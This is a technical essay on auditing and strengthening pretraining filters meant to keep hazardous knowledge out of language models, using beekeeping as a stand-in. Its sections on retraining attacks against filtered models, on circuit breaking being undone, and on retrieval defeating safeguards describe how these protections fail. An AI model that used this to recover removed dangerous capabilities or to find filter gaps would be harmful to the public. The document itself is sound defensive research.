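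The filter must also stay fixed during the audit. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) calculates the sample size needed to show that a search or filter has missed little. Its guarantees hold only if nobody uses the audit's labels to choose or adjust the filter. If the developer reads the missed catalog pages and adds rules to catch them, recall on that sample will rise, partly because the filter now fits those particular pages. The developer can keep the new rules but needs a fresh sample to measure the filter's recall.

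### When the genre labels are wrong

Existing tools have no category for patents or tenders, so an auditor would have to find those by website or layout. WebOrganizer can find product pages and catalogs, but its small model matched its large one on only 91.8 percent of the test pages. A version of the small model that did not see web addresses matched the large one on only 88.9 percent, which matters for collections stored without addresses. The large model itself changed its answer on about 3 percent of the test pages when Wettig and colleagues shuffled the order of the categories and examples in its prompt.

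These errors can hide a genre in which the filter performs poorly. Suppose the software labels 2 percent of the relevant beekeeping papers as catalogs and 10 percent of the relevant catalog pages as something else. The catalog group then contains 450 real catalog pages, of which the filter caught 270, and 190 papers, of which it caught 186. Measured recall for catalogs is 71 percent, but true recall is 60 percent. The gap is large because relevant papers outnumber relevant catalog pages 19 to 1, so the mislabeled 2 percent of papers makes up about 30 percent of the catalog group.

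An auditor can correct for this by asking the labelers to record each document's genre as well as its relevance. The auditor then uses the software's genre labels only to choose where to sample, and calculates each genre's recall from the labelers' genres. The auditor must also sample the groups that the software didn't label as catalogs, since they contain the misplaced catalog pages.

### Why the auditor must read what the filter kept

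Both teams that described a hazard filter in detail read samples of what their filters had removed or flagged. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no amount of such reading can set a useful limit on how much a filter missed. Two corpora could differ only in the documents the filter kept, with none of those documents about beekeeping in one corpus and all of them about beekeeping in the other. An auditor who reads only the removed documents sees the same thing in both cases, so any limit the auditor gives has to allow for the worse one.

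The auditor therefore needs labels from the kept documents too. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) uses the legal term "elusion" for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents the filter missed, the auditor multiplies the number of kept documents by the share of relevant ones in a sample of them. The same calculation for the removed documents estimates how many the filter caught, and the two numbers together give an estimate of recall. This kind of estimate is biased, according to *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), because it is a ratio of uncertain quantities, so its average over many samples would not exactly equal the true recall. It is better to report a range than a single figure.

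### What it means to find nothing

The range can be very wide. Suppose the filter removed 1,000 catalog pages, and experts who read all of them found 300 relevant. It kept ten million others, and the auditor reads a random 3,000 of those and finds no beekeeping.

In the example, there are 200 missed pages among the ten million, and a sample of 3,000 has only about a 6 percent chance of including even one. If the sample includes none, the obvious estimate of recall would wrongly be 100 percent.

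If a sample of the pages a filter kept contains no relevant ones, it sets an upper limit on the share of kept pages that are relevant. If that share were p, the chance of drawing n pages at random without finding a relevant one would be (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 pages, this chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the share is no higher than 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

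A rate of 0.1 percent allows for 10,000 misses in ten million pages, so recall could be as low as 300 out of 10,300, or about 3 percent. An audit of 3,000 pages that found no misses is therefore compatible with any recall from 3 to 100 percent.

To show that the filter missed fewer than 200 pages, the auditor would need a random sample of about 150,000 pages that contained no missed pages. At a minute a page, that is 2,500 hours of expert reading. Better sampling methods can't reduce this to a few thousand pages without giving up the guarantee. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of labels that applies even to methods that use earlier labels to choose the next document. For an audit with 95 percent confidence and at least a 90 percent chance of passing a filter that missed nothing, the minimum here is 42,500 labels on average.

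Their own worked example is much more encouraging because relevant items are common in it. A filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The auditor reads 300 of the unflagged sentences and finds none relevant, then reads 500 of the flagged ones and finds 100 relevant. These counts show with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 85 percent. If one of the 300 had been relevant, that lower bound would have dropped to about 79 percent. In most commercial and official genres, documents that a hazard filter should remove are probably far rarer than the relevant sentences in this example.

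A sample's size can also make a recall estimate look more precise than it is. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that people selling or promoting legal search tools have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately a sample can measure recall. A random sample of 2,400 documents gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points for a question about all documents, such as what share of them are in English. But if only 1 percent of the documents are relevant, the sample contains about 24 relevant ones, and the recall estimate depends only on those. For a filter with 60 percent recall, the margin of error for recall is then about 20 percentage points.

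Reporting on several genres at once takes more labels per genre. To be 95 percent confident that a filter's miss rate in one genre is no higher than 1 percent, an auditor needs a sample of 299 documents with no misses. To be equally confident that this limit holds in ten genres at once, the auditor needs 528 documents from each, again with no misses.

### Searching where misses are likely

An auditor can learn more from each label by concentrating on documents that look suspicious. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this approach on a filter that removed online comments containing any of ten keywords. The filter classified nearly 95 percent of 1.7 million comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. Its accuracy was high because most of the comments were harmless.

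To measure recall with fewer labels, the team had a second classifier score the comments the filter had kept, and sorted them into bins by score. They labeled a few random comments in each bin, used the results to decide which bins needed more labels, and then combined the bins' results in proportion to bin size. The best version needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample. The second classifier can be inaccurate without biasing the result, because it only affects which comments people check. But toxic comments made up 4.1 percent of what the filter had kept, so the reduction may not carry over to much rarer material.

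Suppose the auditor of the beekeeping filter scores the ten million kept catalog pages this way and selects the 20,000 with the highest scores. Experts read a random 2,000 of these and find 15 that the filter should have removed. That suggests about 150 misses among the 20,000, and the auditor can be 95 percent confident that there are at least 90. The filter caught 300 relevant pages, so if it missed at least 90, its recall on catalogs is at most about 77 percent.

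With 2,000 labels, the auditor has shown that the filter handles catalogs worse than papers. Showing that it handles catalogs well would take a huge random sample, because the other 9.98 million pages could contain misses that the second classifier also scored low. So if the blind-spot hypothesis is right and hazard filters have much lower recall on some genre, a fairly small audit could reveal it, but if the hypothesis is wrong, even a large audit might not rule it out.

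The second classifier should be trained on catalog pages. If it were trained on the same papers as the filter, it would probably give low scores to the pages the filter missed, and the enriched sample would be little better than a random one.

### Who labels the documents

Labelers need to understand both the subject and the genre. A biologist could judge a paper on bee diseases but might not see what the specification in a tender for hives would let a buyer do, while a procurement officer might understand the tender but not the paper. Such people are expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP tests and the accompanying document sets.

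Language models are much cheaper, but relevant pages are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. A random sample of 150,000 kept catalog pages would contain about three relevant ones. A model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless pages would flag 1,500 of them. Experts could read those in a few days, so false alarms are manageable. Relevant pages that the model wrongly clears are harder to deal with, because no expert ever sees them.

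Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a correction for this. If the labeler is known to recognize at least 80 percent of relevant pages, the auditor divides the limit on the miss rate by 0.8, so the 10,000 possible misses become 12,500. The auditor has to establish the 80 percent on catalog pages, because a model that does well on papers may have the same weakness as the filter, making the correction too small. The method also covers only the kept documents. In the removed sample, a labeler that wrongly labels pages as beekeeping makes the filter look better than it is, so the auditor needs to check for that separately.

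Experts also disagree with one another. Say two of them label a trial set of 1,000 catalog pages. Both mark 70 as relevant, each marks another 30 that the other doesn't, and both clear the remaining 870. They agree on 94 percent of the pages, but mostly because nearly all of the pages are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

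Each expert marks 10 percent of the pages, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 percent, of them. They agree on 94 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Agreement beyond chance is therefore much weaker than the raw 94 percent suggests.

The disagreement can change the result of the audit. If the filter removed 50 of the 70 pages that both experts marked but only 10 of the 60 that they disagreed about, recall on this set is 71 percent when a page needs both votes and 46 percent when it needs one. Wei and colleagues faced a similar choice because at least ten people had rated each comment. The share of comments counted as toxic depended on how many raters had to call a comment toxic. An auditor should choose the voting rule in advance and report kappa with the result. A third expert can settle the disputed pages, but many disputes probably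 mean that the written rule is too vague.

### Planted test documents

An auditor can avoid the laborious search for rare pages by creating some. The auditor writes 300 catalog pages, adds them to the corpus before filtering, and counts how many the filter removes. The rest are misses, so nobody has to search for them. If the filter removes all 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on its miss rate for pages like these.

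To test a real hazard filter, however, the auditor would have to plant pages containing the knowledge that the developer wants to keep out. A safer method is to build a second filter for beekeeping by the same procedure, deriving both the keywords and the classifier from papers. The auditor can then plant beekeeping papers, catalog pages, patents and tenders and compare the filter's recall on each genre. This tests how well the procedure carries over from papers to other genres. It doesn't measure the hazard filter's recall, since catalogs and papers may share more vocabulary in one field than in another.

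Planted pages also tend to be too uniform, especially if one person or one model writes them all. Anthropic's artificial test documents probably had this problem.

Real pages from known websites avoid that problem. *Essential-Web v1.0* listed 42 web addresses under which people had judged at least 90 percent of the pages to be mathematical. Its subject labels found 98.0 percent of the 16,199 pages from those addresses while selecting only 0.5 percent of the whole collection. A simpler classifier found 98.5 percent but selected almost half of the collection. A recall figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of the corpus that the filter removes.

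For beekeeping, the auditor could list known hive suppliers and count how many of their pages the filter removes. Someone would still have to label the pages, because a supplier's site includes delivery terms and contact forms that the filter ought to keep. Well-known suppliers may also have wordier pages than small ones, which would make recall look higher than it is across the genre.

### Long and damaged documents

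The result also depends on whether the auditor counts documents or passages. If a filter removes 60 single-page listings with one relevant passage each and keeps a 400-page catalog with 40 relevant passages, it has caught 98 percent of the documents (60 of 61) but only 60 percent of the passages (60 of 100).

Labeling passages gives a better idea of how much a model could learn than labeling whole documents, and labelers are less likely to overlook something in a paragraph than in a whole catalog. Whole documents also take longer to read. An average patent of about 10,000 tokens might take half an hour, so 3,000 patents would take 1,500 hours. But a passage can be meaningless without its context, like a row of numbers without column headings, so labelers should be able to see the rest of the document. An auditor who reads only a few passages from each document can't call the whole document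 clean, and has to allow for the unread passages in the estimate.

Tables are also a problem because the software that turns web pages and PDFs into plain text often scrambles or drops them. Suppose a data sheet gives the spacing of hive frames in a table, and the software drops the table. A labeler reading the original PDF would call the data sheet relevant and count a miss, although the model would never see the spacing. Labelers should judge the text that would go into training and use the original only to make sense of that text.

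The auditor can't rely on a small classifier to find the damaged documents. On a random set of web pages, the one behind *Essential-Web v1.0* had a kappa of 0.83 or more with two stronger models on document type, but only 0.27 on errors left by text extraction. The larger model that supplied its training labels scored 0.74 on the same errors. Running the larger model on a sample, or having the labelers record damage as they read, would be safer.

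Auditors should sample scanned and machine-translated patents separately, because their terms may be misspelled or oddly translated. If there are too few to sample, the auditor can deliberately damage copies of clean documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a test in which the auditor alters copies of relevant documents by a fixed procedure, such as one that imitates scanning errors, and counts how often the filter misses a copy. The result applies only to that kind of damage. The originals must be a random sample of all relevant documents, because a sample of those the filter had already caught would leave out the ones that are harder to detect.

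### Keeping the audit from becoming a guide

A successful audit of a real hazard filter produces a list of hazardous documents that the filter missed. This list is more sensitive than the set of documents the filter removed, because experts have confirmed every entry, while many of the removed documents are false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues worked only with proxy material but still withheld their removed documents "in an abundance of caution". An auditor of a real filter has a stronger reason to withhold this list.

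Only the labelers and a few people responsible for the filter need access to the text. They can list the labels by document number, store the list separately from the documents, and destroy it once the developer has removed the misses from the corpus. For each hazardous page, labelers need to record only the clause of the rule that it meets. Notes explaining why the pages are hazardous might be more useful to an attacker than the pages themselves.

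The auditor can publish the number of documents sampled in each genre, the range for recall and the kappa score, but should not break the results down by subject. There are millions of patents, but those on one technique from one office might number only a few dozen, and people could use a low recall figure for that group to decide where to look. A figure for a whole genre still shows which kind of document the filter handles worst, but it doesn't identify any page or fact, and the developer can repair the filter before the figure is published. The benefit to anyone deciding whether to trust the filter seems much larger than the risk.

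Secrecy makes the result harder to check. An outside expert with access could relabel a random part of the sample and publish only the rate of agreement. The auditor could also run the same procedure on a harmless topic such as beekeeping and release everything, including the documents, so that others can look for mistakes in the method.

The developer of a hazard filter should commit to a measure before the audit starts, because it could otherwise choose whichever one makes the filter look best. Wei and colleagues found that platforms have this freedom under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the word.

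## Testing whether the missed text changes what a model can do

An audit may show that a filter catches only 60 percent of the catalog pages it should remove. The missed pages matter only if the model learns something from them and that knowledge helps a person do something they otherwise couldn't. Researchers can study what the model learned by comparing models trained with and without the text, tracing answers back to training documents, or asking questions that only the missed text answers. To find out whether the knowledge helps anyone, they need to run experiments with people.

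### Training with and without a genre

If two models differ only in whether their training corpus contains a genre, any difference in what they can do comes from that genre or from chance. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered biology models this way. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little text for the filtered models to replace what the filter had removed.

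Comparing two models is not enough if the same facts appear in several genres. Suppose a developer trains four models and gives each a beekeeping exam on which guessing would score 25 percent. The scores in this example are invented.

| Beekeeping text in the corpus | Exam score |
|---|---|
| Papers and shop pages | 60% |
| Papers only | 59% |
| Shop pages only | 45% |
| Neither | 30% |

Removing the shop pages lowers the score by 1 point if the papers are kept and by 15 points if the papers are removed too. A developer whose filter removes papers but misses shop pages should therefore compare the last two rows, because comparing the first two would wrongly suggest that shop pages don't matter.

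All four models should still be trained on product pages about other subjects. Otherwise, some might fail only because they were not trained on that style of writing. O'Brien and colleagues checked for a similar problem, since their filter might have removed examples of multiple-choice questions as well as biology. They gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both models' scores on the hazardous questions rose by about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

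Each of the team's full training runs took about 15,600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and a $476,000 compute contract covered all of them. Kandpal and colleagues trained smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens of text, which would take about 200 GPU-hours each at the same efficiency.

A small model may know so little that it scores near chance on a test whatever its training data contains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* studied medical knowledge because models large enough to show dangerous capabilities were too expensive. Glarou and Jaggi, whose largest model had about a billion parameters, measured the probability their models assigned to the correct answer. This measure can reveal a difference before the number of correct answers changes.

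Two teams have run experiments of this kind on commercial or official genres, but they measured only general ability. Kandpal and colleagues trained separate models to decide how much of each source to use, including one trained only on patents. That model can show what patents teach, but not what they add to a corpus that contains everything else. The team also tried leaving out one source, a collection of exercises and similar material, and saw a notable drop on only one benchmark. No one seems to have published the same test for patents.

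Wettig and colleagues changed the mix of formats in the training corpus of a one-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on nine general benchmarks rose from 51.6 to 53.4 percent, so the mix of formats can affect what a model can do. But the team changed the shares of many formats at once, so the gain can't be attributed to fewer product pages or any other single change. None of the nine benchmarks measures hazardous knowledge.

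Experiments of this kind can also show that a filter's misses are not the main problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared image generators trained on different shares of unsafe images and found some unsafe output even when the share was nominally zero. A majority vote rated only 1.0 percent of the 7.85 million images in that training set as unsafe, which the paper considers too few to explain the result. It suggests that the generators combined parts of harmless images. This may be less true of technical facts, since a model can't work out every measurement from related ones. Still, a model trained on neither papers nor shop pages might beat chance on the beekeeping exam by combining facts from elsewhere, and better filtering of papers or shop pages would not prevent that.

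### Tracing answers back to documents

Retraining a model for every genre is expensive, so some researchers start with a finished model and work backward from its answers. The simplest method is to look for exact matches in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for distinctive phrases from a model's answer. Each search takes about 4.5 seconds on average because the team indexed the text in advance. The system needs no graphics processors, but it needs 40 terabytes of fast storage for its index.

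Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. Rewording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the system did much worse than a competing method on passages of more than 15 tokens when variables in the code were renamed. Similarly, an exact search may find a hive maker's shop page if a model repeats a part number from it, but may find nothing if the model explains in its own words what the part does.

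Searching for passages with a similar meaning can find reworded text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this method because estimating the causal effect of each training example would have taken too much computation for a model of that size. However, finding a similar passage in the training data doesn't show that training on it affected the model.

Influence methods are meant to estimate cause by calculating how training on a document changes a model's parameters and whether that change makes a given answer more likely. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied such a method to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in C4, using an 87-terabyte index. For 51.5 percent of about 5,400 facts, at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. An ordinary keyword search had a recall of 84.5 percent.

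The researchers then gave the model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. Passages chosen by influence raised the probability of the answer more than 2.5 times as much as those found by keyword search. The text that most affects whether a model gives a fact therefore often doesn't state that fact. For example, a passage about a person's birthplace can help a model guess their native language. A shop page could influence an answer about hives without containing the answer.

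C4 includes tens of thousands of patents, so the search covered at least one genre of official document. But the questions were about everyday facts, such as which country a park is in. The analysis also sorted passages by whether they stated the fact, not by genre.

Catalogs may be especially hard to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. TRAK, an established influence method, found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when each appeared in 50. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the questions reduced its recall to almost zero.

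The relevant evidence was in a few words of each document, and standard methods averaged it with everything else. Yu and colleagues raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points by changing how the methods measured the model's error and counting only the highest-scoring words. Catalogs often have all the features that caused trouble, since shops copy each other's descriptions, listings look alike, and the relevant line may be one of a thousand. The improved method might help with catalogs, but the team tested it on other kinds of text.

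Researchers can check an influence estimate by retraining the model without the documents in question, but this requires the computation that the estimate was meant to avoid. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Results also depend on the estimation method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claims.

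### Questions from outside the research literature

Because WMDP's questions come from research papers, a model that fails the test can still have learned what is in manuals and catalogs. An auditor could write new questions from those documents and test the model on them without showing it the source. For beekeeping, one question might be which frames fit a certain hive, a detail that suppliers give but that rarely appears in papers.

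The auditor should check that a model can answer each question when given the page, and can't guess the answer from the options alone. The auditor should also search the papers in the corpus for the same fact. If they contain it, a correct answer doesn't show that the model learned it from the supplier.

Such a test needs many questions, because one genre may have only a small effect. If two equally knowledgeable models each answer about 40 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, chance could put their scores 4 percentage points apart. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 questions, though comparing the models question by question can reduce the number.

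Running the questions takes little compute compared with training a model, but writing good ones can take a lot of expert time. O'Brien and colleagues saved much of that time by having a language model write 1,000 questions for a further test. But they based the questions on abstracts from the same collection of dual-use papers they had used to build the filter. No published test of hazardous knowledge seems to have been built from commercial or official documents.

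### How well filtered models resist retraining

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and roughly 300 million tokens of retraining, which amounted to two passes through the dual-use papers. The team ran four versions of this attack, two that adjusted all of a model's parameters and two that trained a small add-on.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly 0.2 percent of the GPU-hours needed for the model's original training. The paper acknowledges that this is "not a very large amount" of retraining and that a few thousand more steps would cost little. It suggests that finding enough high-quality text may be the greater obstacle.

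Retraining the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text did not make them better at answering hazardous questions. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. This difference matters because companies routinely retrain open-weight models for their own purposes.

Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered one, and about 2.1 million when they had also trained it actively against medical text. These results look much less encouraging than those of O'Brien and colleagues, but Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions about specific facts. A model can get better at prediction by picking up the papers'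 style and common vocabulary before it has learned many facts. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed, so the 100,000-token figure is not an estimate of how much text would restore hazardous knowledge.

Neither team tested whether a filtered model is easier to retrain when the filter misses a whole genre. It plausibly could be, because the model would have learned something from the missed documents before anyone tried to restore the knowledge that the filter removed.

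### Models that can look things up

O'Brien and colleagues used their 1,000 new questions to test whether a filtered model could use information it had never learned. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract containing the answer. Given the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complemented filtering. However, no safeguard withstood retraining combined with access to the abstract.

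A model with web search can read a public catalog or patent even if the developer removed it from the training data. For such a model, raising the filter's recall on catalogs from 60 to 95 percent may achieve little while the pages remain online. Better recall would matter more for an open-weight model running offline, or for pages that have since disappeared from the web.

The test probably makes catalogs look easier for a model to use than they are. The team asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially given the abstract, so the model mainly had to find the answer in a short passage. A data sheet seldom includes the reason one of its figures matters. A model trained without text on beekeeping might extract the dimensions of a hive correctly but fail to identify which one affects the bees, or what to search for next. A patent contains more explanation, and a model with search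 can also look up background. O'Brien and colleagues did not test catalogs or patents, so it is unknown how much a filtered model could do with either.

They also point out that if a search tool can find hazardous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model would probably add little. This argument is less convincing if the information is spread over many documents and the person wouldn't recognize or understand the relevant parts.

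### Information or hands-on skill?

Some people worry that models can combine scattered public facts, explain them and answer follow-up questions, so catalogs and patents could matter even if no single document is dangerous. Others argue that information isn't the main obstacle. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practicing and watching others, so they expect a few more facts in a model's training corpus to make little difference to a beginner.

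*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the trial, 76 people could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block hazardous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stood in for dual-use work. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

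The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed a core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Too few people finished in either group for the trial to rule out a benefit from the models. The team had planned for completion rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than the main result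 because the team chose the pooled analysis after the trial.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, so most of the models it tested were about a year and a half old by December 2026. Newer models are much more capable. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because better models and more skilled users could change it.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. This supports the hands-on view. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at one task that people had expected to be hard without tacit skill. On another task, the models often gave wrong technical details, so at least part of the obstacle was a lack of correct information, which a better model might supply.

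Hong and colleagues also argue that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Experts write the questions for many of these tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the beekeeping example, shop pages could raise a model's exam score by 15 points without helping a beginner keep a colony alive.

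The trial can't show whether missed catalogs or patents matter. Both groups could read public web pages, so it measured how much models helped people who already had internet access. It also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. To measure the effect of one genre, a trial would have to compare people using two models that differed only in whether their training included it. If 5 percent of one group succeeded and 7 percent of the other, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It therefore makes sense to compare what the models know first, and to run a trial with people only if the genre makes a large difference.

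## Choosing what to do with a genre the filter covers badly

Suppose an audit finds that a beekeeping filter catches 98 percent of the papers it should remove but only 60 percent of the catalog pages. The developer has at least six options, which differ in what they remove and whom they inconvenience.

| Option | What it removes | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the genre | Nearly all of it, hazardous or not | Everything useful in it | Pages that the genre software mislabels, and the same facts in other genres |
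| Set a stricter threshold for the genre | Documents the classifier already finds somewhat suspicious | Harmless documents on nearby subjects | Documents the classifier doesn't find suspicious at all |
| Retrain the filter on the genre | Documents like the new examples | Expert labeling and a fresh audit | Unusual documents, and other neglected genres |
| Remove passages | Parts of documents | Finer labels and broken context | Facts spread over passages that look harmless |
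| Mark the text | Nothing | Extra training and some needless refusals | The model still has the knowledge |
| Keep a fuller model for vetted users | Dual-use text, from the public model only | Vetting, and a second or more complicated model | Misuse by a vetted user, or theft of the fuller model |

### Dropping, tightening and retraining

Dropping a genre doesn't require judging which documents are hazardous, but it may discard useful text, including text that quality filters rate poorly. Product pages made up only about 3 to 4 percent of the text left after the two quality filters that Wettig and colleagues studied, so dropping them would remove little from a corpus filtered that way. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough compute, a language model can do best with no quality filter.

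Dropping a genre also depends on software that recognizes it. Suppose the beekeeping filter should remove 500 of ten million catalog pages, and the software recognizes 90 percent of catalogs. The developer then loses about nine million pages and still relies on the filter to catch about 50 of the 500.

With a stricter threshold for catalogs, the filter removes a catalog page at a lower hazard score than it would require for a paper. Suppose it now removes one catalog page in a hundred and catches 150 of the 200 relevant pages it used to miss. Recall on catalogs rises from 60 to 90 percent, but the filter also removes about 100,000 harmless pages. These would probably include most pages that sell hives, so the model would learn little about bee equipment of any kind. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed their models' ordinary chemistry and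 biology.

A stricter threshold doesn't help if the missed pages score no higher than pages about shoes. With the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, the developer would also have to extend the keyword list, because the classifier scores only documents that match it.

Retraining addresses the cause more directly, but it takes many labeled catalog pages, and an audit may turn up only about a dozen misses. The labels also have to be accurate. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford flipped some of a classifier's labels before filtering with them. When the labels started out fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

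Their own classifier learned from about three-quarters academic papers and one-quarter web pages. Its F1 score was 0.86 on similar text and 0.89 on web pages alone. A classifier can therefore learn mostly from papers and still work on another kind of text, at least if that text makes up a good share of its training data. But these web pages came from a collection selected for educational value, so few are likely to have been catalogs.

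### Removing passages instead of documents

Rathi and Radford's main experiment compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

To label single tokens, they used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into thousands of features. They kept about 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with weaker activations, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count. They trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to score the entire training corpus.

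The team tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. The first kept them in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The second replaced them with a placeholder and worked better.

With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut in compute. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering also reduced ability in biology less for the same loss of medical ability.

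The gap between 7,000 and 30 overstates the practical difference, because it measures how well models predict text, which the filter directly interferes with. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance. Token filtering had a clearer advantage when the models wrote their own answers to medical questions.

Token removal also made the models harder to retrain. After token removal, Rathi and Radford's largest model needed nearly nine times as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as it did after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found only about a twofold difference in a model of roughly a billion parameters. This may be because their document filter was already strict, removing 20 percent of the corpus.

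Passage-level removal might suit long patents and catalogs, but this is an inference, because neither team tested those genres. The developer could remove one hazardous entry from a long catalog and keep the rest. Removing a 500-token passage from a 10,000-token patent would preserve 95 percent of the text.

Removing only the hazardous passages from a document may not work well. A patent may describe its invention in the summary, the detailed description and the claims, so a filter that finds only one of these leaves the others in place. A classifier may also misjudge a table row that it sees without the column headings. For a short product page, the method has little advantage over removing the whole page, because the hazardous passage may be most of the text.

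Developers may not need token-by-token labels to filter individual tokens. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents could still pick out tokens, and filtered only slightly worse. In another test, they trained a large classifier on the labels of a small, weak one. The large classifier outperformed the small one at labeling tokens but did worse at labeling documents. A developer with few reliable catalog labels might therefore do better with a classifier that labels tokens.

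### Marking text instead of deleting it

*Mark, Don't Erase*, which Lee, Han and Yun of the company NAVER published in July 2026, argues that deletion is the wrong aim. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished model on biology papers with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. It then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company running the model controls the marker and leaves it out when serving the public.

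In the team's main 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2 to 17.9 percent, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Average accuracy on harmless subjects fell from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. A model trained only to refuse answered even fewer hazardous questions correctly, but its average on harmless subjects dropped to 47.9 percent.

When the model had to write out its answers, it refused 87.9 percent of the hazardous questions but also 30.1 percent of ordinary virology questions, which is enough for a scientist to notice. Some of the benefit came from the practice questions. Even without any marking of the papers, the team's combined score for safety and usefulness was 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.83 with marking.

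Lee, Han and Yun acknowledge that retaining hazardous knowledge is a risk if someone gets around the marker. They recommend the method only as one layer of protection, and only for models whose weights stay private. Chen and colleagues similarly objected to earlier marking methods because a model that has learned something harmful may still reveal it.

Marking doesn't solve the genre problem either. Lee, Han and Yun score each sentence by how closely its wording resembles two sets of keywords, a method they call a heuristic with room for improvement. A catalog entry worded differently would go unmarked, and the model would learn it as ordinary text. The model's practice in refusing might still lead it to refuse questions about the entry, but the team's tests covered biology, cybersecurity and general knowledge, and none was built from catalogs.

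### Fuller models for vetted users

A developer could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted users one that was also trained on the removed text. Rathi and Radford suggest this for closed models. The developer wouldn't have to train the second model from scratch, because it could continue training the filtered one on the removed text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge from a single training run. The developer adds a small module for each sensitive subject and directs most of what the model learns from text on that subject into its module. After training, the developer can delete a module from the public version and keep it in a laboratory's version. The team tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming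 language, which can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out text on that subject from the start.

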